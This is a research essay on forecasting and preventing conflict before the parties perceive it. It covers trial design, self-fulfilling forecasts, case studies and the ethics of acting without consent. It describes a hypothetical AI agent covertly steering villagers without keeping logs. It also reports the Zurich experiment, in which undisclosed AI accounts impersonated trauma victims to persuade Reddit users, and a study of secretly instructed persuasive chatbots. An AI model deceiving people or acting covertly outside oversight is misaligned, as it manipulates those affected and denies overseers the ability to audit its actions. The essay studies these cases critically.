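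Comparing villages that got help with villages that didn't can mislead, because agencies usually act where they are most worried. Suppose the pairs of villages that got help would otherwise have fought at a rate of 50%, and help cut this to 25%, while the pairs without help fought at a rate of 20%. A simple comparison would suggest that help causes fighting. Analysts can adjust for differences such as rainfall or past violence, but only if somebody recorded them. If agencies act when the forecast risk reaches 30%, analysts can also compare pairs just above that threshold with pairs just below it, say at 31% and 29%. These pairs should be nearly alike except that only those above the threshold got help. This method is more convincing, but it only measures the effect of help on pairs near the threshold.

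Withholding the action at random solves the problem more directly. If a lottery decides which flagged pairs get help, the helped and unhelped groups will differ only by chance. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that the unhelped group gives an unbiased test of the forecast, whereas including the helped group without adjustment biases the test. Temporarily pausing the intervention also works. The paper's method reweights the helped cases so they can be included in the test, which made it easier to choose the best model in its experiments.

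The lottery also shows whether the action helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that researchers should judge predictive systems by their effects as policy as well as their accuracy. An agent could forecast perfectly and do nothing useful, or forecast poorly and still do more good than harm because its help is welcome everywhere.

### How large a trial would have to be

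A standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of fighting without action and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size and a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none. In every row below, the action halves the rate.

| Rate without action | Rate with action | Cases needed in each group |
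|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | about 80 |
| 30% | 15% | about 120 |
| 8% | 4% | about 550 |
| 1.2% | 0.6% | about 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

A large aid agency could manage 80 pairs of villages in each group. But that figure depends on the agent finding pairs with a 40% risk, which no published forecast has shown to be possible. At the 1.2% rate of ethnic clashes in the Liberian survey, the trial would need nearly 8,000 pairs in all. Treating one village may also affect untreated ones. For example, if the agent pays a bonus for early livestock sales in one village, prices may change at a market where untreated villages also trade. The agency would then have to assign whole markets to one group or the other, which would require even more villages.

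Online disputes are far easier to study. The last row uses the rate from the example of a messaging service with 10 million disputes a year. Even at that rate, a trial would use less than 1% of them. The result would apply to messages on that service but might not hold for disputes between herders and farmers.

Civil wars are at the other extreme. The 8% row matches the share of correct warnings in Mueller and Rauh's civil war example, where the model flagged 214 of every 1,000 country-years. At that rate, monitoring about 160 countries would take more than 30 years to produce the 1,100 warnings the trial requires. Many of those warnings would concern the same few countries year after year, so they would not count as separate cases. Governments are also unlikely to choose at random whether to try to stop a war.

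Withholding help also does harm in smaller cases. If the action cuts the rate from 40% to 20%, leaving 80 pairs without it allows about 16 fights that the agency could have prevented. Withholding help is easiest to defend when the agency can't afford to help every pair it has flagged, because some would go without anyway and choosing them by lottery adds no further harm.

### What unlogged covert action does to the evidence

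A good trial can keep its purpose secret from the participants. An agency could hide the purpose of the livestock bonus from the villagers, log every payment, and give the log to an outside auditor. But if an agent acts covertly and keeps no log, nobody else can check what it achieved. An auditor would see 100 pairs of villages, 20 of which fought, and could not tell which of the other 80 the agent had influenced. The agent's owner could claim success, a critic could say the risk was never real, and the evidence would fit both claims.

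Hidden intervention also distorts other people's forecasts. Suppose a public system such as VIEWS uses rainfall and crop data from the district. If a hidden agent has been calming disputes there in dry years, the public model will underestimate how much drought contributes to conflict. Its forecasts will then be too low for places without such an agent, and for the same villages after someone switches the agent off.

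Two hidden programmes can also spoil each other's tests. If a phone company secretly delays angry messages in the villages that the aid agency is leaving alone for comparison, the agency is no longer comparing its bonus with no intervention. The bonus will look less useful than it is, and the agency can't correct for delays it doesn't know about.

A log held only by the agent's owner solves the problem only partly, because the owner could publish the years when the agent did well and withhold or discard the rest. Depositing dated entries with an independent party before the outcomes are known would prevent this. The entries could stay sealed as long as the owner had a good reason to keep them secret.

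### Forecasts that help to cause violence

Merton used war as one of his examples of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Two governments come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to create it.

An invented example shows why data can't reveal the mistake. Suppose two villages have a 6% risk of fighting if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.8 points to that risk because frightened people arm themselves. Publishing a forecast of 30% then raises the risk to 6 + 0.8 × 30 = 30%. The forecast is stable and perfectly calibrated, even though publishing it made fighting five times as likely.

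A forecaster who started at the correct figure of 6% would also end up at 30%. After the first year the measured risk would be 10.8%, and repeated retraining would raise the forecast to 14.6%, then 17.7%, and so on. Each revision would look like an improvement. Announcing a risk of zero would leave the true risk at 6% and produce a much smaller average error, but retraining would never lead to that forecast, because data gathered under one forecast are weak evidence of the risk under another.

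Governments can react as strongly as villagers. Scognamillo, of the UNDP's crisis-risk unit, told The Economist that predictions of unrest, whether justified or not, will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance. They may also draw unwelcome attention to people who have just become vulnerable. The article connects this worry with a forecast by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), a UN body, which predicted that 304,362 people in Somalia would have to leave their homes over three months. The IOM deliberately made the locations in the published forecast less precise. Scognamillo did not name a crackdown that a forecast had caused. Such a case would be hard to prove, since a government that arrests protest leaders usually has other reasons for doing so.

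Publishing how a system works creates a further risk. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, a Geneva foundation's survey of future research, notes that a public prediction can reveal the threshold at which outsiders are likely to intervene. An armed group could then stage enough violence to draw foreign troops in, or hold its violence just below the threshold to keep them out.

Fear of being attacked can also prompt a first strike. The Scientific American opinion piece *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* argues that leaders who expect war keep their countries armed and distrustful and are more likely to attack first, as Japan did in 1941 and the United States in 2003. It gives an example from Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which a mathematician predicts a civil war and keeps the prediction to himself. If he had published it, one side might have started the war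 sooner in the hope of a quick victory.

How much a forecast justifies depends on how near the danger is. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*, Silverstone distinguishes pre-emption, striking first on signs of a coming attack, from preventive war, which he says political leaders often mislabel as pre-emption. He considers pre-emption legitimate self-defence when the enemy is in the final stages of preparing to attack. A 30% risk of fighting within six months falls far short of that standard. But a frightened village council might not draw the distinction, particularly if the forecast came from a computer and the other village had seen it too.

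Keeping the forecast secret stops people from reacting to it, which is the best argument for what the IOM did, but they can still react to what the agent does. If the agent expects a farmer and a herder to quarrel and delays the farmer's messages, the herder may start the quarrel because he got no reply.

### Did the UN prevent a war in Macedonia?

In December 1992 the UN Security Council approved sending peacekeepers to Macedonia, which had declared independence from Yugoslavia the year before. It was the Council's first deployment of peacekeepers to a country where no war had begun. They stayed until early 1999, when China vetoed an extension. *Managing Conflicts Non-Violently Through Preventive Action* (Ackermann, 1999) reports that many people had predicted the war in Croatia would spread to Macedonia next, and that these predictions intensified when fighting reached Bosnia. Macedonia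 avoided the bloodshed of the other breakaway republics.

The UN's preventive deployment in Macedonia could be an example of a self-negating forecast for a whole country. The deployment was early and open, and Macedonia's president wanted the troops. A comparison with Bosnia seems to support the UN, because Ackermann mentions that Bosnia's president had asked for a preventive force and did not receive one.

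But the choice between the two countries was not random. The United States contributed a token force to the Macedonian mission partly because Macedonia was safer for peacekeepers than Croatia or Bosnia, where European observers were already under fire. The threat of invasion may have been small from the start. Ackermann attributes the peace to several factors. The Better Evidence Project, a research collection at George Mason University, also describes dealings between the government and Albanian leaders that peacefully resolved a potentially violent conflict, and cites a separate European monitoring mission that began in 1992.

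One peaceful outcome can't show which of these explanations is right. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that the force halved the risk of war or did nothing, and puts the risk without it at 40%. The chance of peace was then 80% if the force worked and 60% if it did not. Learning that peace held should raise the analyst's confidence that the force worked from 50% to only 57%. Direct evidence of how the force worked, such as a document showing that someone cancelled a planned attack because of the troops, would raise it much more.

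Later events are also hard to interpret. In 2001, two years after the peacekeepers left, ethnic Albanian rebels fought the Macedonian government for several months. The force may have been holding such a conflict back, or the 1999 war in neighbouring Kosovo may have created a new danger.

Lebamoff (2024), in *What Lessons Can Be Learned from the United Nations Preventive Deployment Mission*, asks why the UN has never repeated a mission that so many people considered a success. She blames flawed learning between field staff and UN headquarters. Another reason may be that a preventive mission has little to show funders, since its best possible result is that no conflict breaks out.

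### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In 2021 and 2022, the American and British governments forecast a Russian attack on Ukraine and tried to prevent it, but Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) report in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021 – Summer 2022* that US intelligence pointed to a significant attack as early as October 2021. By December, US officials believed that Russia had 70,000 troops near Ukraine and could deploy up to 175,000. The two governments publicly released much of this intelligence. Stars and Stripes (2022) describes the disclosures as an unprecedented effort to deter Vladimir Putin by exposing his plans.

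Many of the people warned did not believe the warnings. NBC New York's *US Intel Predicted and Openly Shared Many of Russia's Invasion Plans* reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, spent months publicly playing down the American warnings. French military intelligence knew about the build-up but reasoned that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that an adversary thinks the way you do. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine for talks when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to get him out.

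The warnings also included dates that passed without an attack. Officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, and President Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Gustafson and colleagues count both dates as wrong. That is the natural reading, but publicity may have delayed the attack, which was one of the campaign's aims. Observers outside the Kremlin can't tell whether planners postponed an attack after it was exposed or had never scheduled it for that day.

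If Putin had called off the invasion altogether, the problem would have been much worse. After a build-up and months of alarm but no war, the French analysts would have seemed right, and the Americans would have seemed to have exaggerated. The warnings look impressive today because they did not prevent the invasion they predicted.

Sources disagree about whether the warnings failed in their main purpose. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes deterring the invasion as the main policy aim and concludes that public disclosure has limited power to deter an adversary. NDU Press (2023) says the primary goal was to convince allies and deterrence was secondary. By that standard the campaign did fairly well. Gustafson and colleagues credit the warnings with giving Western governments time to equip and train Ukrainian forces and with helping to produce a united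 response. Jones adds that, according to US intercepts, the disclosures disturbed Russian officers and made them doubt the security of their plans.

Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprinted account drawing on more than 100 interviews, reports that the same agencies, the CIA and Britain's MI6, foresaw the invasion but wrongly took a swift Russian victory for granted. The warnings may partly explain this error, since they helped Ukraine prepare. But Jones attributes it to a misjudgement of both armies, and the agencies have begun to review it as their own mistake.

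### Judging old warnings in hindsight

After a disaster, people search the files for signs that somebody saw it coming, and usually find some. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) examines how governments and international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It challenges the common view that good warnings were available but leaders lacked the will to act.

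Rwanda is the standard example of that view. The book's chapter on the genocide, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), re-examines the sources that other writers cite as early warnings. Most contained no actual warning and were more ambiguous than those writers claim. The chapter separates indications, which are facts that might point to coming violence, from warnings, which are claims that it is coming. A report of militia training is an indication. It becomes part of a warning when an analyst concludes from it that mass killing is likely and tells someone who could respond.

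Meyer and colleagues attribute the overestimate partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. A reader who knows about the genocide will notice the report of militia training and overlook the reports beside it that suggested a peace deal would hold. Officials at the time had to read all of them without knowing which mattered. That difficulty doesn't excuse every failure to act. According to King's College London, Meyer hopes clearer warnings would make it easier to hold decision-makers accountable when they reject a trustworthy source.

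The choice of cases adds to the distortion. Proctor (2025), in a review of *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, notes a long-standing complaint that studies of intelligence concentrate on failures and neglect successes. The book does include one success, in which general warnings to Norwegian officials about hostile buyers of sensitive companies led to a law that the government later used to intervene in the sale of a firm to a buyer connected with Russia. This success is unusually easy to verify because the sale was already under way when the government intervened.

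Wars that never started rarely leave a visible trace, and the warnings about them tend to stay in the files. A fair assessment of the warnings before the Rwandan genocide would have to include every prediction of mass killing from those years, including those about countries that stayed at peace.

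## What early action has achieved, in the open and in secret

The best evidence on prevention comes from randomised trials, but these are rare and mostly test mild measures on small disputes. The evidence on harsher measures comes from statistical models and non-randomised comparisons. The table lists the main options in the village case, from least to most intrusive.

| Measure | Example in the village case |
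|---|---|
| Watch | Keep checking rainfall, prices and planting plans |
| Tell the parties | Explain to both councils that the new fields will block the river path |
| Offer help | Pay for a mediator, or train villagers to settle disputes |
| Alert an authority | Send the forecast to the district police |
| Apply pressure | Threaten to withdraw aid from a village that refuses to talk |
| Use force | Ask the government to send soldiers |

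Secrecy can make any of these more intrusive. The villagers might not mind an agency that tracks rainfall, but they would probably object to one that reads their messages without telling them. Watching alone prevents nothing unless people know they are being watched and change their behavior as a result.

### Warning people that a conversation may turn hostile

On r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Some of the arguments end in insults. Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, tested a browser extension called ConvoWizard that warns users before this happens. It works in three steps:

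1. When a user clicks "reply", a model estimates the chance that the next comment will be uncivil. Its developers trained it on comments that the forum's moderators had removed.
2. If the score is above 0.55, a red box tells the user that the conversation is tense.
3. While the user types, the software recalculates the score every five seconds with the draft included, and shows whether the draft would raise or lower the tension.

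The software never blocks or changes a message. The moderators agreed to the study and announced it on the forum, and everyone who used the tool had volunteered.

In the first phase, 47 people used ConvoWizard for a month and completed a survey. Fourteen of them finished a second, two-month phase, in which the software showed its warnings only in some discussions, chosen at random. Chang and colleagues then compared 334 pairs of replies. Each pair came from the same person at the same level of estimated risk, one with the tool on and one with it off.

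In risky conversations, people spent an average of 190 seconds on a reply when they saw warnings and 174 seconds when they did not. With warnings, they also asked more questions. The estimated risk tended to fall slightly as they revised their drafts with warnings and to rise slightly without them.

These are small effects on how people write, and Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the conversations stayed civil. The falling risk score is also weak evidence, because it comes from the same model that gave users feedback. One participant "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange". The reply may have become kinder, or it may only have lost the words the model flagged.

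In the survey, 54% of participants said the warnings had kept them out of a fight. But 62% said false alarms were a common problem, while 34% said missed tension was. One participant complained that the tool "seemed to say everything was in danger of tension".

This study is unusually close to the idea of acting before the parties perceive a conflict. Some participants said the tool had detected tension they would have missed, and almost 80% said they had some doubt about their ability to tell when a discussion was going wrong. So a warning can sometimes alert people to something they don't know, and they can act on it without anyone managing them.

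It's less clear that a warning would help the two villages. A commenter can easily avoid an insult, but settling the villages' dispute requires somebody to give up land or a route to the river. Chang and colleagues checked volunteers' posting histories to keep out people who might use the warnings to provoke others. An aid agency can't screen village councils that way, and a council that wanted the land could use the warning to prepare for a conflict.

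### Teaching people to settle disputes

The strongest evidence for early help comes from Liberia, from the same towns and villages where Blair and colleagues tried to predict violence. Civil war had displaced most of the rural population between 1989 and 2003. People came home to find others farming their land, and many records were gone.

In 2009 and 2010, the UN refugee agency and a Liberian organisation trained over 12,000 people in negotiation and mediation, about a sixth of the adults in each participating community. The workshops took eight days, spread over two months. Participants practised solving their own disputes, mediating between neighbours and controlling their anger. *Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) describes the effects after three years.

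The researchers randomly assigned 116 of 246 communities to receive the training and randomised the order of training. The money ran out after 86 had been trained, so the other 30 joined the comparison group. Because the order was random, this did not bias the comparison.

After one year, residents of trained communities were 28% less likely to have an unresolved land dispute, but most of the differences in violence were small enough to be due to chance. After three years, training no longer helped people resolve disputes, but the disputes turned hostile much less often. In the table, "hostile" means the dispute involved threats, destruction of property or physical violence.

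| Three years after the training | Without training | With training | Statistically clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a serious land dispute in the past year | 8.7% | 9.5% | No |
| Residents with a hostile land dispute | 4.1% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Land disputes that turned hostile | 47.6% | 28.3% | Yes |
| Land disputes with physical violence | 20.2% | 14.5% | No |

The training made people less likely to threaten each other or trample crops once they had a quarrel. In Pondy's terms, it did not prevent latent conflicts from becoming perceived ones. The share of residents with a hostile land dispute fell by 28%, better than the 20% success rate in the earlier hypothetical example of when to act on a forecast.

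The trainers taught general skills to people who did not yet know what they would argue about, so the programme also didn't depend on predicting any particular quarrel. This avoids much of the consent problem described earlier, since villagers can agree to a course on settling disputes without anyone first telling them about the river path.

All these outcomes are self-reported, and people who have been taught not to threaten their neighbours may be less willing to admit doing so. Hartman and colleagues doubt that this explains the results. If trained residents were only trying to give the right answers, they probably would also have repeated the workshops' other lessons, such as those on empathy and bias, but they did not. That's a good argument, though observations of actual disputes would be more convincing.

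The programme had a $1.2 million grant, or about $100 per person trained. Hartman and colleagues estimate that it breaks even after three years only if preventing one violent dispute is worth twice the average Liberian's annual income.

People in trained communities also felt slightly less secure in their land rights. The loss was mainly among people without political connections, perhaps because informal settlements let powerful neighbours keep cases out of court. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. They had also reported more extrajudicial punishment in the trained communities in their 2014 paper on the first year.

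These results probably carry over well to disputes between individual farmers and herders, but they are much weaker evidence about fighting between whole villages, and weaker still about civil war. Local quarrels in Liberia sometimes spread. In 2010, a girl's unexplained death in one of the comparison villages led to ethnic riots across the county. But such riots are far too rare for a trial of 246 communities to show whether training prevents them.

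### AI mediators that choose when to speak

An AI mediator would be much cheaper than sending two trainers to live in a village for months. But it would have to judge when to speak, because people often settle a disagreement faster without an interruption. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) bases a test of this skill on six negotiation exercises published by Harvard Law School. In one, a drug company and a health insurer can't agree on the price of a new medicine.

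All the negotiators in the test were simulated. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played each party from a description of that party's role and preferences. The researchers compared negotiations with no mediator, with a simple AI mediator and with a more elaborate one.

The elaborate mediator looked for four kinds of trouble during the conversation: clashing views of the facts, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication. It scored how badly the situation needed intervention and intervened only if the score passed a threshold. When it intervened, it drafted three responses and used the one it rated highest.

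Another AI model scored how far the parties agreed on each topic. In the hardest version, where the parties were told to compete, agreement rose by 10.7 percentage points with the elaborate mediator and 7.0 with the simple one. The elaborate mediator also responded in about 4 seconds instead of 16, though this matters little in a dispute that takes months to develop.

The 3.6-point difference is modest and may partly reflect the scoring. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored the level of agreement and also ran the mediators in the main comparison, so the scores may be biased towards the model's own style of argument. Liu and colleagues report that their measures match human judgements, which makes this bias less of a concern.

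The simulated parties are a bigger problem. A simulated herder has no cattle to lose, doesn't have to defend a compromise to his family and can't decide never to speak to the mediator again. The test is useful for comparing designs before anyone tries them on people, but it gives no estimate of how many real fights an AI mediator would prevent. The simulated parties are also already negotiating and know what they disagree about, whereas the agent in the village case would have to persuade people to attend a meeting about a problem they haven't noticed.

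### Passing the warning to officials or police

Alerting an authority only helps if the authority does something useful. Researchers, technology developers and officials discussed this at a conference in Stockholm in June 2026. The Center on International Cooperation's conference report, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, treats trust, accountability and political will as harder questions than the state of the data and models. It also asks who early-warning systems serve and who they belong to.

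One of the report's three authors works for VIEWS, so this view isn't held only by people who distrust forecasting. But the report summarizes discussions and doesn't measure how often each obstacle stops a response.

In 2013, Chicago police tried out a list of 426 people whom a model had identified as at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence. Local commanders received the names and were supposed to take preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it.

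People on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or a homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. The comparison was not randomised, so the people on the list may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not see.

The model may still have been accurate, and the people on the list might still have been helped. The police had a prediction but no clear plan for using it, and they were already used to investigating and arresting people. Offering the same 426 people a job or a mediator might have had a different effect. If anyone had counted the arrests as proof that the model had picked the right people, the list could also have looked more accurate than it was.

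The lesson for the village case is to consider what the recipient of a warning usually does. A development office that hears about the river path might plan a new one, while the district police might question young men from both villages. The Chicago numbers don't apply to political conflict, since the list concerned individuals in a city where shootings were already common.

### Sending soldiers

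The largest claimed success for open intervention is UN peacekeeping. *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (Hegre, Hultman and Nygård, 2019) estimated from past conflicts how a mission changes the chance that fighting will begin, escalate, continue or return. It then used those estimates to simulate 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies.

In the most ambitious scenario, the UN would have spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates. The missions would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds compared with a world without peacekeepers, and saved 150,000 lives. That comes to about $1.3 million per life, not counting the economic damage prevented.

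The estimate depends on the assumption that peacekeepers caused the differences in the historical data, but the UN doesn't choose its missions at random. Its missions will look more effective than they are if it avoids the most dangerous wars, and less effective if it mainly goes where peace is fragile.

The simulation also assumes that the Security Council would agree to send the troops. In *U.N. Peacekeeping Really Can Be Effective* (2018), a shorter article for general readers, the same researchers ask whether an early mission could have changed the war in Syria, where the Council never agreed on one.

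The headline figures are hard to apply to latent conflict, mainly because they combine four different effects. They include wars that ended sooner and wars that did not return, so they don't show how many wars peacekeepers would prevent before the first death. The Macedonian mission alone isn't enough evidence to answer that question. Sending soldiers would also be far out of proportion to a dispute over a blocked river path.

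### Secret action against governments

States were secretly trying to influence foreign politics long before AI existed. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six open attempts by the United States to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. The covert methods ranged from paying for election campaigns to supporting coups and armed rebels.

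About four in ten of the covert attempts brought a US-backed government to power. O'Rourke also found that countries whose governments the United States had overthrown were more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing afterwards. Some of that violence might have happened anyway, because the United States often intervened in countries that were already unstable. Her list also includes only operations that have come to light, and those that stayed secret may have gone better or worse.

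This evidence has limited relevance to an AI agent that wants two villages to stay at peace. American officials were trying to gain an ally, not prevent a fight, and arming rebels has little in common with offering a bonus for selling livestock early. But the record is evidence against the idea that secret action is precise. Officials with large budgets and years to plan failed more often than they succeeded, even by their own standard of who ended up in power.

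### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

The best-known secret experiment with AI took place on r/ChangeMyView, the forum where Chang and colleagues had openly tested their warnings. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used more than 30 accounts to post AI-written comments without the forum's knowledge, to test whether AI could change people's minds outside a laboratory.

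Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure. Software picked out new posts that the AI models could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each one to one of three kinds of reply. A "generic" reply used only the post. For a "personalised" reply, another AI model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. A "community" reply came from a model trained on comments that had succeeded on the forum.

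For every post, the software produced 16 replies, and another AI model chose the best. One of the accounts then posted it, usually after about 15 minutes. Forum members mark comments that change their view with a symbol called a delta, so the researchers could count successes.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% |
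| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community AI | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human | 3% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also dropped posts that were later deleted, which cut the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's reported success rate would be too high.

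The comparison between the kinds of AI reply is more reliable because the replies were assigned at random, and it suggests that profiling people achieved very little. Personalised replies did about one percentage point better than generic ones, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent that secretly collects personal information would need better evidence than this that the information helps.

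The experiment also provides no evidence that secrecy made the AI more persuasive, because it had no comparison group of people who knew they were reading AI comments. The researchers told the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. That may be true, but an openly labelled AI might have done just as well with people who had asked for counterarguments.

### What happened when the experiment became known

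The researchers informed the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. A researcher read every comment to check that it was not harmful, but this review did not prevent these impersonations.

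In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The AI claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of them. Including comments that referred to somebody else's identity raises the share to 67%, but this category is broad, since even a general remark about teenagers counted. An AI model labelled the comments, though the researchers checked samples of its work.

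The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university initially defended publication, arguing that the study had produced important insights and carried minimal risks. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish, and that the university's ethics committee planned to consult online communities before approving similar studies.

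The experiment also harmed people who had no part in it. Retraction Watch quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. No one appears to have measured how much trust members lost or for how long.

The success rates probably don't carry over to latent political conflict, because the people in the experiment had invited strangers to change their minds, often about matters in which they had little at stake. How people reacted when they found out is more relevant. The researchers disclosed the experiment themselves and apologised for breaking the forum's rules, and many people still felt manipulated. In the village case, the service that had deceived people would also handle their payments, so they could not give it up as easily as a Reddit user can stop visiting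 a forum.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A much larger experiment found that hidden persuasion by AI had very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups.

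For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that the researchers had secretly told to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. A second group used the normal chatbot. A third also used the normal chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which an AI openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

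The hidden arguments moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the question, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When it did bring up basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. More mentions didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had the most openings received over twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but changed their views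 no more.

Participants also seem to have noticed something, since those who received hidden arguments were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that an agent's hidden messages would be easier to detect if they were longer or more frequent.

The tenfold difference probably exaggerates the advantage of openness. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, and such effects fade. In a related test on views about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 after three weeks. Participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material, which could have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

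The two experiments hid different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the one from Zurich. On Reddit, people knew that the commenter wanted to change their minds but not that it was an AI, whereas Velez and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it had been told to persuade them. The Reddit accounts could therefore argue at length about the subject the person had raised, while the chatbot had to wait for an opening and then be brief.

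An agent that tried to calm the two villages with hints in everyday messages would face the same limits as the chatbot. It could mention new paths or shared grazing only when someone raised a related subject, and it would have to drop the matter quickly to avoid suspicion. Villagers' views about a neighbouring group that might take their land are also likely to be harder to shift than Americans' views on basic income, about which many have no firm opinion.

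Other hidden measures don't rely on persuasion. The bonus for early livestock sales gives herders a reason to sell whether or not they know its purpose, and a delayed message arrives late regardless of what anyone believes. These experiments didn't test such measures, so nobody knows how many fights they would prevent or cause.

None of these studies tested secrecy by itself, either. The open and hidden arguments about basic income differed in length and focus as well as in what people knew. An aid agency could test secrecy alone by offering the same bonus in two randomly chosen groups of villages and explaining its purpose in only one. If herders who knew the purpose sold just as many animals, the agency would have no practical reason to hide it.

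## Acting without the parties' knowledge or consent

If the aid agency ran that test and found that herders sold more animals when nobody told them why the bonus existed, it would have a practical reason to hide its purpose. The herders could still object that the agency had steered them, and showing that the steering worked would not answer their objection.

### Reasons not to ask

The strongest argument for acting without consent is that fighting harms people who never chose it. If young men from the two villages fight at the river, a stray bullet may kill a child, and families miles away may lose the market they depend on. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. On this principle, others may stop an attack without the attacker's consent.

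Mill also accepted that governments may take precautions against crimes before they happen. But he warned that the power to prevent is easier to abuse than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. The farmers ploughing new fields are working their own land and mean no harm, yet a forecaster could describe the ploughing as a step towards bloodshed. Mill's principle clearly allows the police to stop a man who is raising a machete, but it is a much weaker reason to manage the lives of everyone whose ordinary plans make a fight more likely, especially when 70 out of 100 such pairs of villages would never have fought.

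A defender of the agent could compare it to a doctor who finds an unconscious woman bleeding by the road. The doctor doesn't wait for her permission, because she would almost certainly give it. Mill argued that if there is no time to warn a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, an official may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, since the man does not want to fall into the river. Likewise, hardly anyone in the two villages wants a fight over a path.

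Mill thought that if the bridge is dangerous but not certain to collapse, others should warn the man and let him decide, unless he is a child or in no state to think. This counts against the agent, because a bridge with a 30% risk of collapse would probably hold. The doctor also can't ask her patient, but the agent has six months to ask and a phone service that reaches both villages. Nearly every patient wants the bleeding stopped, but herders may disagree about whether a more peaceful dry season is worth a smaller herd.

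The agency's best reply is that asking could start the fight. A warning can frighten people into arming themselves, as the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast showed. If that is likely here, secrecy may be the only way to help. But the agency would need evidence that it is likely, because secrecy is also convenient and people readily believe what suits them. It could first speak to one trusted elder in each village, or present both councils with the problem and a plan for a new path. If even that would probably lead to violence, the villagers are already so hostile that they may be more aware of the conflict than the agent assumed.

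### Four kinds of consent

People use the word "consent" for several different things, and only some of them involve anybody agreeing.

| Kind of consent | Meaning | Can people give it about a conflict they don't perceive? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | They understand the proposal and agree to it | No, because explaining the proposal reveals the conflict |
| Advance | They agree now to certain steps that someone may take later | Yes, if they understand what kinds of step they are allowing |
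| Presumed | Someone predicts that they would agree if asked | No, because it is another person's prediction |
| Hypothetical | Reasonable, well-informed people would agree | No, because it is an argument and not an agreement |

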